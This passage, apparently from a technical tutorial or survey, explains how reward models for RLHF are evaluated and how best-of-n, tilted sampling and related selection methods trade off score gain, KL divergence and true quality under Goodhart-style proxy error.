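*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that comes closer to testing a pool. It has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers to their own question. The other contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from a single language model, and a program checked whether each response was correct. For this second part, PPE reports how often the reward model scores a correct response above an incorrect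 one, which estimates rank accuracy. It also runs best-of-n for every n up to 32, and on programming problems many reward models performed worse as n grew.

Rank accuracy on the verified half was low in 2024. Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model, ranked 69% of the pairs correctly on average, with 79% on MATH but only 59% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nemotron-4-340B, a much larger reward model, ranked 49% correctly on programming problems, which is no better than guessing. These results are much lower than the GSM8K figures, partly because the reward models are older and partly because the team removed most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses were correct.

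To test whether PPE predicts how people judge models trained with a reward model, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of an 8B Llama model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and its top choice became the preferred response in a training pair. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. The benchmark's correlation with the votes was 0.77, and accuracy on individual pairs predicted the votes best. How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots barely predicted them. A reward model's lowest score across types of prompt predicted the votes better than its average did, which suggests that one weak area can make a reward model less useful for training. The experiment covered only nine reward models and one method of training, so it doesn't directly show how well PPE predicts best-of-n performance on other tasks.

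### When accuracy predicts the result of selection

Benchmarks rest on the assumption that a more accurate reward model leads to better selections. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairings. For each pairing, they divided the gain in gold score from optimising against the proxy by the gain from optimising against the gold model. A ratio of 1 means that the proxy's errors did not reduce the gain, and the shortfall from 1 is the policy regret.

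Accuracy on the original *RewardBench* data had a rank correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results.

A simple calculation shows what accuracy would predict if nothing worse than noise were involved. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normal, as in the simplest case that Gao and colleagues worked out. The share of pairs in the right order is then

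½ + arctan(σR / σε) / π

where σR and σε are the standard deviations of quality and noise. If the two are equal, the reward model gets 75% of pairs right, and true quality rises by half as much as the score. At 88% accuracy it rises by about 86% as much. Wen and colleagues plotted the same relationship and found reward models that fell well away from it. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as selection grew stronger. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, although some of the proxies in the two groups had similar accuracy. Accuracy measures how many errors a reward model makes, but over-optimisation also depends on where in the score distribution they are.

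The same study compared tests with five responses per prompt against tests with two. For best-of-n, the correlation between accuracy and the result rose from 0.635 with two responses to 0.656 with five, and other measures of agreement reached up to 0.677. These gains are small compared with the uncertainty of about 0.04 on the two-response figure, but nearly every measure improved. For a fixed number of scored responses, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. But ranking more responses takes more human comparisons. When the number of comparisons was fixed, extra responses helped best-of-n at first, but the benefit soon faded, and they did not significantly help PPO.

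The choice of prompts made a clearer difference. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other kinds of prompt. High accuracy on chat prompts is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will select good maths answers.

It is safer to test on responses from the base model, though the evidence that this helps is mixed. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a large effect. One of its reward models, trained only on other models' responses, put 76% of pairs in the right order when the responses came from those models and 59% when they came from the model to be trained. Another, trained only on responses from the model to be trained, got 63% on the other models' responses and 66% on that model's own. The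 first would therefore look much better on a general test set, even though it is worse at judging the model to be trained. The two papers probably disagree because they made their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which adds similar noise to judgements of every model's responses, whereas real reward models differ in which responses they have learned to judge.

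Razin and colleagues also state that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. If the scores put every pair of responses in the right order, the highest-scoring draw is also the best draw, and no rule that must return one of the n draws can do better. But the result requires perfect accuracy. As E shows, a reward model that is 92% accurate can still be disastrous at large n.

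In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the size of the gaps between scores determines how strongly each update pushes the model towards better responses. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores. Dividing all the gaps by 10 cuts the variance by a factor of 100 and raises this lower bound by a factor of about 4.6. In the worst case, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be far slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

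In their experiments, they trained a 2.8B language model with five ordinary reward models, a gold reward model, and a version of the gold model that kept its ranking but squeezed its scores together. The squeezed version was perfectly accurate, yet it improved the language model's gold score more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one round of training, the improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The negative correlation depends heavily on including the squeezed model, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. When training ran long enough with an imperfect reward model, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

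Best-of-n would make the same choices with the squeezed scores. In tilted sampling, squeezing the scores has the same effect as lowering λ, so raising λ can undo it if all the gaps have shrunk by the same factor.

### Limits set by human preference

Even a perfect reward model can't agree with 100% of human labels, because people disagree with each other. In the human half of PPE, the best reward model agreed with 66.6% of the votes, and a group of language-model judges voting together agreed with only 68.6%. These results aren't directly comparable to a rank accuracy of 0.88 on maths, because the highest possible scores differ.

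The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which gives an idea of how low the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy can be. Suppose a reward model always predicts what most labelers would choose. If every pair of responses is equally hard to judge, each labeler sides with the majority 84% of the time, so the reward model scores 84%. If labelers instead agree completely on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, they still agree 73% of the time overall, but the best possible score is 73%. The ceiling for labelers like these is therefore between 73% and 84%. It could be even lower for Chatbot Arena, because its voters may differ from these labelers and its pairs come from strong chatbots whose answers are often close in quality.

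Random disagreement among labelers makes a reward model look worse than it is. If a reward model matches the majority on 90% of pairs, and each labeler sides with the majority 84% of the time, the model's measured accuracy against single labelers will be about 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16, or 77%. Collecting several votes on each pair and comparing the reward model with the majority removes much of this effect. The votes also show which pairs are nearly even, and getting those wrong does little harm.

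Some disagreement comes from users wanting different things rather than from noise. Suppose 60% of users want short answers to a type of question and 40% want detailed ones. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on everyone's choices scores the short answer log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. Best-of-n then returns the short answer whenever both are in the draw, so the same 40% of users keep getting the kind they don't want. If the two answers start out equally likely, tilted sampling with λ = 1 returns the short one 60% of the time. This reproduces the split in opinion, but only 52% of users get the kind they prefer because the answers aren't matched to the people who want them. No single score can do better than 60% here, because it can't depend on who is asking.

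A benchmark that combines many people's votes can't show whether a reward model works for one group of users and fails for another. PPE draws on 6,120 people so that no one person's taste dominates, which makes sense for measuring average preference. On the short and detailed answers, a reward model that follows the majority is 60% accurate overall, but 100% accurate for one group and 0% for the other. If the data includes who gave each label, it's worth calculating rank accuracy separately for each group of users.

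Biases that people share have the opposite effect and keep measured accuracy high. If labelers tend to prefer long or neatly formatted answers regardless of content, a reward model will learn the same preference, and a test labeled by similar people will count it as correct. Frick and colleagues found signs of this in their votes. The human half of PPE predicted Arena ratings slightly less well when the ratings were statistically adjusted for style, while the verified half predicted them equally well either way. The human half therefore seems to partly measure taste in style.

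PPE also includes a crude baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that judges answers by length. Its rank accuracy was 50% on MATH and 31% on programming problems. If it always picks the longer answer, then the correct program was the shorter one in about 69% of the programming pairs. A reward model that favors longer answers would be at a serious disadvantage on those pairs, even if favoring length helped it predict human votes.

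We can check a reward model for length bias by splitting labelled correct–incorrect pairs into those where the correct response is longer and those where it is shorter, then calculating rank accuracy for each group. If the results are 95% and 60%, the reward model relies heavily on length, though overall accuracy could still look respectable if correct responses are usually longer. The 60% figure suggests that best-of-n with a large n would often select responses that are long and wrong. The same comparison works for headings, bullet points, a confident tone or any other feature that a program can count. The labels must not share the bias, so verified correctness is the best choice where it exists. For open-ended writing, labelers can compare versions of an answer that differ only in length or formatting.

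## Calculating how far selection moves the score

We can calculate how much selection raises the score, and how far it moves the output from the base model, without quality labels. Both results hold even if the scores are a poor measure of quality.

### Where the winner comes from

A response's score quantile (u) is the share of responses to the same prompt that score lower. If no two responses tie, the quantiles of the base model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner of best-of-n has a quantile of at most u only if all n draws do, and the chance of that is uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

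n · u^(n−1)

Best-of-n is nu^(n−1) times as likely as the base model to return a response at quantile u. With n = 4, the top response becomes four times as likely and the median response half as likely.

With n = 64, the chance that no draw comes from the top 1% of scores is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%, so the winner comes from the top 1% about 47% of the time. Gui and colleagues round this to half and point out that a fault in the top 1% can therefore determine which response wins while barely changing any average over all responses.

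The winner's average quantile is n/(n + 1), which is 80% for best-of-4 and 98.5% for best-of-64. The winner outscores a fresh draw from the base model with the same probability, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest.

A response with a sizeable probability covers a range of quantiles instead of a single one. In the leap-year example, 80% of the base model's answers score below D and 95% score no higher than D. Best-of-4 therefore returns D with probability 0.95⁴ − 0.80⁴, or about 40%.

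To get the average score of the best of n draws, we average the score at each quantile u with weight n · u^(n−1). If scores follow a standard normal distribution, this average is 1.03 for best-of-4, 1.77 for best-of-16 and 2.34 for best-of-64. Going from 16 draws to 64 adds only about 0.58.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

The KL divergence from the base model is the average, over the responses that selection returns, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. For best-of-n this is the average of log(n · u^(n−1)), or

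log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u over winners)

For a single draw, −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the smallest −log u of the n draws, and the smallest of n such values has mean 1/n. The average of log u is therefore −1/n, and

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 1.84 for best-of-16 and 3.17 for best-of-64. Its formula doesn't depend on the reward model. A useless reward model that gave each text an arbitrary but fixed number would give the same KL divergence as a perfect one, so the KL divergence measures only how far the output has moved.

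*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound when the model has a finite set of possible responses, though many papers used it as if it were exact. The derivation treats every quantile as a separate response. If one response fills the block from 0.80 to 0.95, the formula counts a shift from the lower end of the block to the upper end, even though both ends are the same response.

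The formula log n − (n − 1)/n can give a value much larger than the true KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model. Suppose the base model has two equally likely responses and the reward model scores one higher. Best-of-n returns the higher-scoring one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

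Beirami and colleagues also show that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws from the base model are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the gap at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats, so the formula is practically exact for long answers. It is much less accurate for prompts with short, predictable answers. When a 9B Gemma model answered "What is the capital of France?", the formula was quite inaccurate even at about 20 draws.

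Ties have the same effect. For the judge that gives its top mark to 30% of responses, the KL divergence of best-of-n with random tie-breaking stays below log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, for any n.

Beirami and colleagues give a tighter bound that uses the base model's probability of the top-scoring response, ε:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

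In the leap-year example the top-scoring answer is E, with ε = 0.05. For best-of-64 the true value is 2.79 nats, the bound gives 2.84 and the simple formula gives 3.17. With a real model nobody knows which possible response scores highest, so Beirami and colleagues use the probability of the response that best-of-n returned as ε and average the resulting bounds over many runs. They conjecture that this average is still an upper bound but have no proof. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests agree with the conjecture.

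Published charts of score against KL divergence that use the simple formula therefore show a KL divergence for best-of-n that is at least as large as the true value.

### The mean score and KL divergence of tilted sampling

For tilted sampling, one function gives both the mean score and the KL divergence. It is the logarithm of the moment-generating function of the scores:

K(λ) = log E[exp(λS)]

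where E is the average over the base model's responses. The quantity inside the logarithm is the constant Z from the formula for the tilted distribution. Differentiating K gives

K′(λ) = E[S · exp(λS)] / E[exp(λS)]

The right-hand side weights each score by exp(λS) and divides by the total weight, so it is the mean score under tilted sampling. The second derivative is the variance of the scores under tilted sampling. Since a variance is never negative, raising λ never lowers the mean score. A response with score S becomes exp(λS − K(λ)) times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is

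λ · K′(λ) − K(λ)

In the leap-year example with λ = 1, E[exp(λS)] is 8.34, so K, its natural log, is 2.12. The mean score after tilting is 2.85, so the KL divergence is 2.85 − 2.12 = 0.73 nats.

If scores are normal with mean μ and variance σ², then K(λ) = λμ + λ²σ²/2. Tilting raises the mean by λσ² and leaves the distribution normal with the same variance. The KL divergence from the original distribution is λ²σ²/2 nats. For small λ, these formulas are good approximations for most other distributions. They work fairly well even for the five leap-year answers at λ = 1. The variance of those scores is 1.43, so the predicted mean is 1.35 + 1.43 = 2.78 and the predicted KL divergence is 0.71 nats.

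Tilting with λ = 1 raises the mean of normally distributed scores by one point if their standard deviation is 1, with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats from the original distribution. If the standard deviation is 3, the mean rises by nine points, or three standard deviations, and the KL divergence is 4.5 nats. For a given n, best-of-n has the same KL divergence in both cases.

We can estimate K from a pool by averaging exp(λS) over its scores, but only if the pool contains many responses near the tilted mean. When the tilted mean is three standard deviations above the original mean, a pool of 1,000 normal scores has only one or two scores that high, and the estimate depends almost entirely on them.

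### The two methods on normal scores

The table compares best-of-n and tilted sampling on standard normal scores, with λ chosen so that tilted sampling has the same mean score as best-of-n. Because the scores have variance 1, this λ equals that mean.

| n | Mean score | KL, best-of-n | KL, tilted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.56 |
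| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 5.25 |

At the same average score, tilted sampling must have a lower KL divergence than best-of-n, because it gives the highest average score for its KL divergence. The difference, 0.28 nats at n = 16, equals the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the tilted one, by the identity used earlier to show that the tilted distribution is optimal. The difference grows with n but shrinks as a share of best-of-n's KL divergence, from 18% at n = 2 to 11% at n = 1,000.

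The extra nats for best-of-16 reflect its narrower spread of scores. Its winners have a standard deviation of about 0.54, while tilting leaves the standard deviation at 1. Tilted sampling with the same mean returns a response from the lower half of the base distribution 4% of the time, compared with once in 65,536 runs for best-of-16. About 11% of tilted responses also score above 3, compared with 2% for best-of-16. Two methods with the same average score can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on the accuracy of the reward model's highest scores.

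### Rescaling the scores

Suppose a base model has five equally likely responses with scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Squaring every score, or taking its square root, keeps the responses in the same order. The table shows how often each method returns each response, with λ = 1 for tilted sampling.

| Score s | Best-of-4, any version | Tilted on s | Tilted on √s | Tilted on s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
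| 1 | 2% | 3% | 13% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 28% | 23% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | 59% | 64% | 35% | 100% |
| KL (nats) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 1.60 |

Best-of-4 behaves the same way in all three cases because it depends only on which score is highest. Tilted sampling goes from mildly favoring the top response to returning it almost every time. Soft best-of-n also changes, and if five draws include each response once, it picks each one with exactly the probability shown in the tilted columns.

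Changing λ can undo a rescaling of the scores only if the rescaling multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor. Squaring the scores makes the gap between 3 and 4 seven times as large but leaves the gap between 0 and 1 unchanged, so no choice of λ can undo it.

The spacing between scores may be meaningful. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, exp(S(a) − S(b)) is the odds that people prefer a to b. Tilting with λ = 1 multiplies the ratio of a's probability to b's by those odds, so if people prefer a to b three to one, that ratio triples. Best-of-n ignores the spacing, which is a disadvantage if the spacing is accurate.

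Rescaling the scores leaves best-of-n unchanged only if the rescaling is strictly increasing, so that different scores stay different. Capping the scores at 3, for example, ties the top two responses, and best-of-4 then returns each of them 44% of the time.

### Heavy-tailed scores

Tilted sampling requires E[exp(λS)] to be finite. Suppose the scores have a heavy, power-law tail, where the share of responses scoring above s is s⁻³ for every s above 1. For any positive λ, exp(λs) grows faster than s⁻³ shrinks, so E[exp(λS)] is infinite. The tilted probabilities then can't be normalized to add up to one, so the tilted distribution does not exist.

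An exponential tail is the borderline case. If the share of responses scoring above s is e⁻ˢ, tilted sampling is defined only for λ below 1. The mean score is then 1/(1 − λ), which grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

Under a heavy tail, no distribution has the highest average score for a given number of nats. With the power law above, suppose we replace 1% of the base model's responses with responses that score above 1,000. The average score rises by about 15 for at most 0.21 nats. If we instead replace 0.5% with responses that score above a million, the average rises by about 7,500 for the same 0.21 nats. We can always raise it further by choosing rarer, higher-scoring responses. The proof by Kwa and colleagues uses this mechanism.

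A real language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so the average is finite and the tilted distribution exists. But the tilted distribution depends heavily on the few highest scores. For example, if 10,000 equally likely responses have scores that follow the power law as closely as possible, the two highest scores are about 21.5 and 17.1. The top response then gets about 1% of the tilted probability when λ = 0.25 and about 99% when λ = 1. If the scores were standard normal instead, the top response would get only about 0.3% when λ = 1.

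With more responses, the jump comes at a smaller λ. A billion responses following the same power law would have a top score of 1,000, and the response with that score would get most of the probability once λ passed about 0.02. For scores like these, raising λ has little effect on the base model's distribution until nearly all the probability abruptly shifts to the highest-scoring response.

### Sampling from an approximate tilt

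The number of draws that soft best-of-n needs to get close to the tilted distribution depends on how unevenly exp(λS) is spread. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and soft best-of-n is at most

log(1 + CV²/n)

where CV is the standard deviation of exp(λS) divided by its mean. For normal scores, CV² is exp(λ²σ²) − 1. If tilting moves the mean up by one standard deviation, 16 draws keep the divergence below about 0.10 nats. For a move of 1.77 standard deviations, the bound is 0.85 nats with 16 draws and 0.02 with 1,000. A move of three standard deviations needs about 77,000 draws to bring the bound down to 0.10. With a heavy tail, CV is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

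If every score lies between 0 and 1, the paper's simpler result is that any λ up to log(1 + 4nδ) keeps the divergence within δ nats. For n = 64 and δ = 0.1, λ can be up to about 3.3.

The lower KL divergence of tilting therefore requires extra draws. No rule that returns one of 16 draws can have a higher average score than best-of-16, which averages 1.77 on standard normal scores. Soft best-of-16 always averages less, so soft best-of-n needs more than 16 draws to reach that mean.

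A threshold rule draws responses one at a time and returns the first to score above a chosen level. If a share w of responses pass, the rule needs 1/w draws on average, and Beirami and colleagues show that its KL divergence from the base model is log(1/w) nats. To match the average quantile of best-of-16, w has to be 2/17. The rule then needs 8.5 draws on average instead of 16, but its divergence is 2.14 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16.

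Khalaf and colleagues introduced best-of-Poisson, which has one setting, μ. It picks a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, draws that many responses plus one, and returns the highest-scoring. The extra response guarantees that there is always something to return. The winner's quantile is below u with probability u · exp(−μ(1 − u)), and its density is

(1 + μu) · exp(−μ(1 − u))

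If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tilted density is proportional to exp(λu). The best-of-Poisson density has almost the same shape, because its extra factor, 1 + μu, changes slowly near the top, where most winning scores are. In numerical tests, Khalaf and colleagues found that best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the original distribution was never more than about 0.007 nats above that of a tilted distribution with the same mean score.

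That accuracy is only a small advantage, because ordinary best-of-n also does well on evenly spread scores. Its gap in the same comparison is at most about 0.023 nats, at n = 3. The more useful feature of best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any positive value. For example, μ = 0.5 gives a selection strength between a single draw and best-of-2.

Best-of-Poisson also uses only the ranking of the scores, so it approximates a distribution tilted by the score quantile, however the original scores were distributed. Khalaf and colleagues describe it as a stand-in for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is accurate only if the training also uses quantiles as rewards. Training on the original scores has a different tilted distribution as its target, which could be much more concentrated on a few top responses.

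Soft best-of-n is easier to adapt, because its picking rule can include terms besides the score. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) use it to also change the base model's temperature. To make each response's probability proportional to P(y)^α · exp(λS(y)), they draw from the base model as usual and add (α − 1) · log P(y) to λS(y) before picking. An α above 1 favours responses that are already likely under the base model. The divergence from this target also shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

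### When best-of-n is close to a tilt

Best-of-n is a tilt by log u, so it matches a tilt by the score when the score is a constant plus a multiple of log u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that this is the only case of exact equality when no two responses tie. Scores of this form have a fixed upper limit, are most common at that limit, and become exponentially rarer below it.

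The further the upper tail extends beyond that shape, the more KL divergence best-of-n requires compared with tilting to reach the same mean score. The table shows the KL divergence tilting requires to match the mean score of best-of-16, which has a KL divergence of 1.835 nats in every row.

| Distribution of scores | KL, tilted sampling |
|---|---|
| Constant plus a multiple of log u | 1.835 |
| Evenly spread between two limits | 1.833 |
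| Normal | 1.559 |
| Exponential upper tail | 1.163 |
| Power-law upper tail | no minimum; can be as close to 0 as we like |

Some theoretical results describe best-of-n as equivalent to tilting for long texts. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves this under strong assumptions, including that the model draws each token independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the proof to models in which each token depends on the ones just before it and the score is a sum of contributions from neighbouring tokens. They let n grow exponentially with the length of the text and show that the KL divergence per token between the best-of-n and tilted distributions goes to zero.

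This is a weak kind of closeness, because the total divergence can keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the text's length. It also requires an unrealistic number of draws. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token text would need e²⁰ draws, or about 485 million. Wang and colleagues note that best-of-n doesn't necessarily approximate the tilted distribution at finite n.

In numerical tests on smaller problems, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* found that the divergence between the two methods stayed below 0.01 nats for randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, the paper reports only that the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats. It may also be larger for real reward models, whose scores can have long upper tails.

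*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* includes a three-response example where best-of-n and tilting differ. The responses have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 returns them 32%, 50% and 19% of the time, for an average score of 0.24 and a KL divergence of 0.42 nats from the original distribution. Tilting reaches the same average with a divergence of 0.21 nats by returning them 55%, 21% and 24% of the time. Most of best-of-4's divergence comes from promoting the middle response, which ranks well but scores only slightly higher than the worst one. Tilting barely changes the middle response's probability and promotes the top one, which accounts for nearly all the increase in average score.

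## Predicting what selection does to true quality

Stronger selection raises the score even if the reward model is useless. The effect of selection on true quality depends on the calibration curve Q(u), which is the average true quality of the responses at score quantile u.

### From the calibration curve to average quality

Changing n changes only the quantile that the winner comes from. The winner's quantile has density n · u^(n−1), and a winner at quantile u is on average as good as any other response at that quantile. The average true quality of best-of-n is therefore

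V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

Gui and colleagues base their analysis on this identity, which Khalaf and colleagues used earlier. The identity means a single calibration curve gives the average quality for every n.

In the leap-year example, the calibration curve is a step function. It equals 0.3 for the bottom 30% of the ranking (answer A), 1.2 from there up to the 60% mark (B), 2.0 up to 80% (C) and 3.0 up to 95% (D), then drops to 1.0 for the top 5% (E). Weighting these values by how often best-of-4 selects each answer gives the average quality of 2.11 in the earlier table.

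We can also calculate what one more draw is worth. An extra draw matters only if it beats the best of the first n. The chance that the first n draws all fall below quantile u and the next one lands above it is uⁿ(1 − u), so the extra draw changes average quality by

V(n + 1) − V(n) = sum over all steps in Q of (size of step) · uⁿ(1 − u)

For a smooth curve, the sum becomes an integral. In the leap-year example, going from five draws to six raises quality by 0.092 through the three upward steps and lowers it by 0.077 through the drop at E. Going from six to seven raises it by 0.068 and lowers it by 0.074, so quality peaks at n = 6.

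Every weight uⁿ(1 − u) is positive, so an extra draw can lower average quality only if the calibration curve Q falls somewhere. Gui and colleagues prove the stronger result that V(n) never has more turns than Q, though it can have fewer. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) does the same or moves in one direction throughout, so once an extra draw stops helping, further draws won't help either. Averaging over many prompts can break this pattern, because easy and hard prompts may peak at different quantiles and give the averaged curve several turns.

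Tilted sampling also gives more weight to the high-score end of the calibration curve, so raising λ can't lower average quality unless Q falls somewhere. Average quality changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and score under the current tilted distribution. In the leap-year example, this covariance is positive until λ is about 1, where average quality peaks at 1.89, and negative afterwards. Best-of-n reaches a higher peak, 2.17, because it gives more weight to D before E dominates the samples.

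### Why a small defect stays hidden

Suppose two reward models have the same calibration curve except in the top share δ of scores. Best-of-n selects a response from that top share only if at least one draw lands there, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For δ = 0.001, this probability is 1.6% with 16 draws and 63% with 1,000. If quality lies between 0 and 1, the average quality of the selected responses can therefore differ between the two models by at most 0.016 at n = 16. The difference between the curves has most of its effect only once n is around 1/δ.

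The leap-year example shows this if we cut E's probability from 5% to 0.01% and give the difference to D. Average quality then peaks at 2.99 when n = 31. It is still 2.81 at n = 1,000 but drops to 1.74 at n = 10,000. A developer who tested every n up to 100 would see a loss of only about 0.01 after the peak and could easily mistake the decline for a plateau.

For the same reason, testing up to some n can't rule out that quality falls at larger n. Gui and colleagues show that for any observed quality curve, there is another that is almost identical up to that n but eventually returns to its base model's average.

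The 1/δ rule does not protect tilted sampling, which can return a very rare response often if its score is high enough.

### When the error doesn't depend on quality

To predict the shape of Q, we need a model of the reward model's mistakes. The simplest one is S = R + ε, where the error ε is independent of the quality R. If both are normal, then

E[R | S = s] = E[R] + (s − E[S]) · Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(ε))

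This is regression to the mean. The fraction at the end is the share of any gain in average score that is a gain in true quality, whatever the selection method. It is one half when the variances are equal. With both variances equal to 1, best-of-16 raises the score by 2.50 and quality by 1.25. A perfect reward model would raise quality by 1.77, so the noise removes 29% of the possible gain, and this percentage is the same at every n.

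Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Quality fell in their experiments, which can't happen in this model, so they concluded that independent normal noise wasn't the only problem.

A low correlation between score and quality among top-scoring responses can be misleading, because selecting higher scores still improves quality. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 over all responses but only 0.32 among those scoring more than two standard deviations above the mean, because those scores are all close together. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses "benign" for cases like this, where the correlation goes to zero at the top while expected quality keeps rising.

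In tilted sampling, the factor exp(λS) splits into exp(λR) · exp(λε). Because the error ε is independent of true quality R, quality ends up with the same distribution as if we had tilted by R itself. The error therefore doesn't reduce the gain in quality at a given λ, but it does increase the KL divergence. With both variances equal to 1 and λ = 1, quality rises by 1 and the KL divergence is 1 nat, whereas tilting by true quality would give the same rise with a divergence of 0.5 nats.

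### Three outcomes for bounded quality

If the error isn't normal, very high scores may say much less about quality. Take a maths problem where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the base model is right half the time. A score of s requires an error of s − 1 if the answer is correct and an error of s if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of being correct at score s = base odds × p(s − 1) / p(s)

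where p is the density of the error. The table shows the chance that an answer is correct under three kinds of error. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace error has exponential tails on both sides and a scale of 1. The Student t error has three degrees of freedom, which gives it a heavy, power-law tail.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student t error |
|---|---|---|---|
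| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that an answer scoring 10 is almost certainly correct. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error rarer by the same factor, so an answer scoring above 1 is no more likely to be correct than one scoring 1. With Student t errors, an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99, so an answer scoring 100 is hardly more likely to be correct than a random one.

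Gui and colleagues prove that the same three outcomes hold for any bounded quality with independent errors. As n grows, average quality approaches the maximum under normal errors. Under Laplace errors with scale b, average quality levels off at the average we would get by tilting the true quality with λ = 1/b. Under heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the base model's average.

With normal errors, true quality approaches its maximum more slowly than any power of n, while with Laplace errors it levels off after relatively few draws. For Student t errors in the example above, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes these values. Quality falls slowly beyond the best n. With three degrees of freedom, best-of-1,000 still picks a correct answer about 58% of the time, compared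 with 50% for a random draw.

A more accurate reward model delays the fall in quality but does not prevent it. In simulations with heavy-tailed errors (2.5 degrees of freedom), quality peaked at n = 12 when the correlation between score and quality was 0.5, and at n = 32 when it was 0.95. Between the peak and n = 512, quality fell by 0.50 standard deviations at the lower correlation and 0.30 at the higher. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A slightly heavy tail may therefore behave like a light one at practical values of n.

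Conversely, a light tail doesn't guarantee that quality keeps rising. Suppose 90% of errors are normal with standard deviation 0.3, and the other 10% are normal with standard deviation 3. In the maths example, an answer is correct 99% of the time at a score of 1, but only 57% of the time at a score of 3, because almost all scores of 3 come from the group with the larger standard deviation. The probability returns to 96% at a score of 30, which no practical number of draws would reach.

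Gui and colleagues prove that an independent error never makes Q fall if it is log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Normal, Laplace and logistic errors are all log-concave. For any independent error that isn't log-concave, there is some two-valued quality for which Q falls.

### KL penalties and high thresholds

Kwa and colleagues study the same question when quality has no upper limit. They consider both training a policy (a new version of the language model) with a KL penalty and keeping only responses that score above a threshold t. The table summarises their results.

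| | Heavy-tailed error | Light-tailed, independent error |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Some policies have an arbitrarily high average score, almost no KL divergence and no more quality than the base model | The optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as the penalty shrinks |
| Threshold t | Average quality returns to the base average as t rises | Average quality grows without limit as t rises |

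The heavy-tail result for KL penalties, called catastrophic Goodhart, doesn't require the reward model's error to be independent of true quality. As shown earlier, a tiny KL divergence can raise the average score as far as we like when scores are heavy-tailed, but it can raise average quality only slightly when quality is light-tailed.

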